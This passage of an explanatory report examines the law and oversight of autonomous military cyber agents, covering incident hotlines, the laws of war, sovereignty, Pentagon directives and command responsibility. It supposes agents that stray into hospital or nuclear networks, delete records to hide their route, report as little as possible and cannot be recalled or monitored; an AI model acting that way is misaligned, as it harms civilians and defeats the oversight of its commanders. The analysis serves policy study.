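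The word "incidents" is broad enough to include a military agent that strays into a nuclear network, but neither statement defines the term. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that the proposals before the summit included notices about autonomous actions that the other side might mistake for an attack. Such notices would cover this kind of event. Jiang's separate call for a dedicated military hotline suggests he did not expect a general channel to be enough.

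Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to handle cases where agents enter foreign systems without permission, or accidents that cause serious harm, such as shutting down a hospital. Sisson added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Such rules alone would not lead to reports about secret military agents.

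Progress has been slow. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for a direct channel to report serious incidents, but did not say whether it was working. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

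Even with a working line, a government could give a warning only if it knew that its agent had strayed, and an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE would report as little as possible. The government would also have to admit to a secret operation, perhaps during a war, and the other side would have to believe that the intrusion was an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it unclear how either government could assure the other that an intrusion was not deliberate. Sending the agent's identifying details and a working recall order with the warning might help, because the defenders could then find and remove the agent themselves. But this would also show them how to find the sender's other agents, so a government at war would probably do it only if it feared a nuclear response more than the loss of the whole operation.

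## Law, orders and responsibility

A government that warns its enemy about a stray agent also admits that the agent is its own. A state is legally responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, even when soldiers exceed their orders, and that conduct includes releasing software. If an American agent unlawfully disables a hospital's computers, the United States owes reparation even if nobody in Washington intended the harm. It is harder to say which person is responsible when nobody approved the step that caused the harm. That depends largely on what the law and the commander's orders required before release.

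### Duties in war

The main duties come from Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties as customary law. Distinction means attacking only military objectives, defined as objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose loss would give the attacker a definite advantage at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing means that limit civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

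The National Academies describe an American military view that these rules apply to hacking as they do to bombing, so a force that may lawfully bomb a target may also attack it with software. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a set of 154 rules with commentary, takes much the same approach. International lawyers wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, with Michael Schmitt as editor. It gives their opinions and does not bind any government.

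The centre later published *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), edited by Rain Liivoja and Ann Väljataga. In it, Tim McFarland treats autonomy as a question of how people and machines share control. If that is right, the duties stay with the people who plan and launch an attack, but those people must fulfil them earlier and with less information.

### An agent in a provider's network

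Suppose a brigade headquarters rents a line from a commercial internet provider that also serves a hospital and 40,000 households. The enemy releases an agent to disable the server that sends the brigade's orders. The agent has to find its own route to that server through the provider's machines.

A software agent that only passes through a system is probably not carrying out an attack, which the Tallinn Manual defines as an operation reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. Those conducting the operation must still take constant care to spare civilians.

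The agent then finds that it can stop the orders by disabling the headquarters' server or by shutting down a provider's router that carries both headquarters and hospital traffic. Under the Tallinn rules, military use makes the router a military objective even though civilians use it too. The principle of distinction alone would therefore allow either attack.

The other duties favour attacking the server rather than the router. When two targets offer a similar military advantage, the Protocol requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians less. If only the router is within reach, the attacker has to weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage. The Tallinn experts did not count mere inconvenience as harm, so the loss of home internet for an evening would count for little, but a patient's suffering because doctors cannot open her records would count heavily.

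The commander has to judge this before releasing the agent, without knowing which route it will take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping the orders is worth 10 units, shutting down the router would do 30 units of civilian harm, and there is a 10% chance that the agent will choose the router. If the whole release counts as one attack, the expected civilian harm is 3 units, and the commander may think it acceptable. If shutting down the router counts as a separate attack, the harm is three times the gain, and that attack is unlawful however unlikely it was. The law provides no such units, and lawyers have not settled which act counts as the attack. A commander can usually avoid the problem by forbidding the agent to disable anything that belongs to the provider. This keeps the hospital connected, though the agent may then fail.

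Calling off the attack is harder. The headquarters might move out an hour after launch, and a clinic might take over its rooms and its line. Once this becomes clear, the commander has to stop the agent if it can still be reached. If it can't, the commander may argue that stopping it was not feasible, but that is a weak excuse if he or she chose an agent that could not receive orders. Built-in limits, such as an expiry date or a last check of the target, are more important when the agent cannot be reached.

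If the provider's machines are in a neutral country, the law of neutrality also applies. The Tallinn Manual accepts that a country at war may send military traffic over the public internet, even through neutral territory. But an agent that installs itself on a company's servers in a neutral country and attacks from there is using them as a base, which is much harder to justify legally.

### Whether lost data counts as damage

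Now suppose the agent deletes the provider's customer records to hide its route. Every machine still works, but the records are gone.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that data is not an object, because nobody can see or touch it. In their view, deleting civilian data is not in itself an attack on a civilian object, but it becomes an attack if it is likely to hurt someone or stop a machine from working. They disagreed about when a machine counts as having stopped working. Some thought it must need a physical part replaced, while others thought it was enough that the operating system had to be reinstalled.

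Governments also disagree about whether the law protects data. Roy Schondorf, then Israel's deputy attorney general, said in a 2020 speech that only tangible things can be objects under the present law. France's defence ministry took a broader view in a 2019 paper on international law in cyberspace. The ministry considers civilian content data, such as bank or medical records, to be protected, and regards an operation as an attack if it stops the target system from providing its service, even temporarily. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, argues that excluding essential civilian data would create a serious gap, since civilian paper files are already protected.

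The difference matters for cases like Viasat, where the attackers overwrote the modems' memory without permanently damaging them. This was clearly an attack under the French view, but it is arguable under the narrowest Tallinn view. A coalition whose members disagree would be wise to give its agents the stricter rule, since one agent may pass through several members' operations and cannot switch rules between them.

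### Outside war

Attackers have good reason to break in before a war begins, when the law of war does not yet apply. The main legal question then is whether the agent violates another state's sovereignty, meaning that state's authority over its own territory. A related rule forbids states from coercing each other in matters that each is free to decide for itself. Schmitt considers these two rules the ones that cyber operations are most likely to break.

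The Tallinn experts agreed that causing physical damage in another country violates its sovereignty, and most thought that causing some loss of function does too. They could not agree on whether an agent that merely sits on a server violates sovereignty. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no separate rule on sovereignty for cyber operations, beyond the ban on coercive intervention. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel said that an infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace does not necessarily break international law. The African Union's common position of 2024 is the strictest of these, treating any unauthorised access by a state to computers in another country as unlawful, however little harm it does.

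The government that sends a hidden agent into a provider's network might therefore consider it lawful even if the government that finds it does not. The agent may also breach sovereignty by accident. If it crashes the provider's server while looking for a route, most of these lawyers would see a breach, even though its presence alone might not have been one.

### Directive 3000.09 leaves out cyber

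The best-known American rules on autonomous weapons do not cover these agents. The January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", as did the first version in 2012. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, said that several other policies, which he did not name, governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

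Even if the directive had covered cyber agents, it would not have banned them. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the older version of the directive did not require a human in the loop either, and that the phrase never appeared in it. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

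But it also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. The Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to build a new version of itself for each device, which would make the retesting requirement hard to meet.

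President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, and requires a review every year. No updated text appears to be public, so the exclusion probably still stands. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. Congress may also act. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but its approval does not make them law.

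### What applies instead

American cyber operations are subject to the law of war and to rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may act. According to the National Academies, such rules might specify when to carry out a cyber attack, what it may target, how long it may last, whom to inform, and who may grant exceptions. An agent that reaches the limit of a rule while out of contact cannot ask for an exception, as a person could, so its orders must require it to stop there.

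A 2018 presidential order lets the defence secretary approve some operations. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. Just Security proposes a stricter procedure for the most capable agents, similar to the one for covert action, which the president must approve in writing. Secret military cyber operations are generally exempt from that requirement because Congress classed them as traditional military activity in 2018.

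The White House's cyber strategy of 6 March 2026, as quoted by Just Security, pledges to adopt agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". This is a promise rather than a rule. The only limit in the quoted sentence is the word "securely", which does not specify who must approve an agent's actions.

The June memorandum is stricter. It says all AI that the national security agencies adopt must be designed to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. The requirement has no exception for cyber operations, so read literally it would rule out an attacking agent that nobody can monitor or correct. A Pentagon lawyer might reply that triggers and expiry dates give enough control, and the classified annex the memorandum provides for could also deal with such cases. The memorandum's sentence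 on commanders' accountability covers privacy and civil liberties, not harm to foreign civilians.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. Armed forces have good reason to want this, but it would prevent a supplier from acting as a last safeguard. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes a related dispute in which Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful. For cyber agents, that standard depends on questions lawyers have not settled, such as the legal status of data.

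American targeting doctrine is moving in the same direction. A revision approved in April describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The doctrine covers targeting in general. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

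### How Army Cyber Command grants permission

Army Cyber Command decides task by task whether an agent may work without human intervention. Ceder reports that staff first watch the agent do a routine job, and the command's governance board then decides whether it may continue on its own. According to MeriTalk, Task Force Lexington considers for each job whether the agent can do it alone or a person should still review the result, and the command gives agents more freedom gradually as they prove reliable.

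This is a sensible procedure for defence, because the Army can limit permission to jobs it has seen the agent do. The command has not published who sits on the board, how many errors the board tolerates or whether it reviews attacks. A good record on the Army's own network would be poor evidence of how an agent behaves on an enemy's network.

Written principles do not guarantee supervision either. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Monitoring is the part of the policy that matters most for an autonomous agent. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the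 department's principles for responsible AI, which are in a memo rather than a binding instruction. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey is too small to represent all the projects, and some of the systems were at an early stage.

### Other states and the UN

Britain's rules are broader. The defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A 2024 directive on dependable AI applies to defence AI in general and requires organisations to name senior officers responsible for it. This makes it easier to establish who is accountable, although "context-appropriate" gives a commander as much discretion as the American term "appropriate".

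China has proposed a much narrower category. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, it listed five features of the weapons it considered unacceptable: they are lethal, work without human control at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately and evolve by learning. An attacking agent in an air-gapped network might have most of these features, but it would usually fall outside the category because it disables computers and does not directly kill anyone.

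The UN talks have the same gap. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its current mandate is to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus, so one government can block the result. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for a resolution on further talks, but Just Security noted in March 2026 that no binding agreement had emerged.

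States discuss cyber operations in separate talks. They finished one round in July 2025 and agreed to set up a permanent forum. Their voluntary norms discourage damage to critical infrastructure in peacetime, but none deals specifically with agents that choose their own targets. Autonomous cyber agents are therefore not directly covered by these talks, which are about hacking by people, or by the talks about weapons that kill.

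### Who answers

In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that a commander can be responsible for releasing an autonomous weapon without approving each step, because a person still decides to use it. An artillery officer does not steer a shell after firing it, but is responsible for choosing the target and knowing how far shells usually stray. The commander of a cyber agent could likewise be responsible for its list of machines, permitted actions and time limit. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, applies this idea to other autonomous weapons. According to the department's summary, its 2023 directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates them to act with appropriate care and under the law of war.

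The philosopher Robert Sparrow took the opposing view in *Killer Robots* (2007). If a machine truly makes its own choices, he argued, it is unfair to blame its programmer or commander for them, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical because it must be possible to justly hold someone responsible for deaths in war. The same problem could arise if a software agent took a route nobody foresaw and wrecked a hospital's network on the way.

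A commander may know that something will go wrong without knowing what, which weakens the objection. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of doing unlawful harm on each machine and visits 2,000 machines, the chance of at least one such act is 86%. A commander who knew these figures could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. Commanders also choose how precise their orders are. One who tells an agent to neutralise whatever supports the brigade is more to blame for harm to the hospital than one who forbade it to touch the provider's equipment and had good reason to expect it to obey.

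Sparrow's point is stronger in criminal law. The International Criminal Court's statute punishes people who intentionally attack civilians, or who launch an attack knowing that it will do clearly excessive harm. Carelessness is generally not enough. Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but software cannot commit a crime. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020), Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias examined how this doctrine might apply. Even if courts would not extend it to software, an army can discipline an officer for neglecting a duty without proving a war crime.

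The link between a commander and the harm an agent does weakens as the limits on the agent loosen, but it does not break completely. Adm. Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that people must be confident AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reports. A commander can have good grounds for that confidence when an agent defends the force's own machines or attacks a short list of known targets. The grounds are much weaker when an agent has to explore an unknown network, and if it does harm there, the state will probably pay and nobody will go to prison.

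Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people contribute to an operation. A programmer wrote the guard, a company trained the model, an intelligence officer described the target, a lawyer approved the plan and a commander gave the order. Each may have made a small mistake that would have been harmless without the others. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), by Marta Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, therefore stresses the need to trace harm back to human conduct. A named officer could sign a document for each release that lists its targets, limits and known error rates. Because the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE's agents to destroy themselves when they finish, this document might be the best remaining evidence of what they had been allowed to do.
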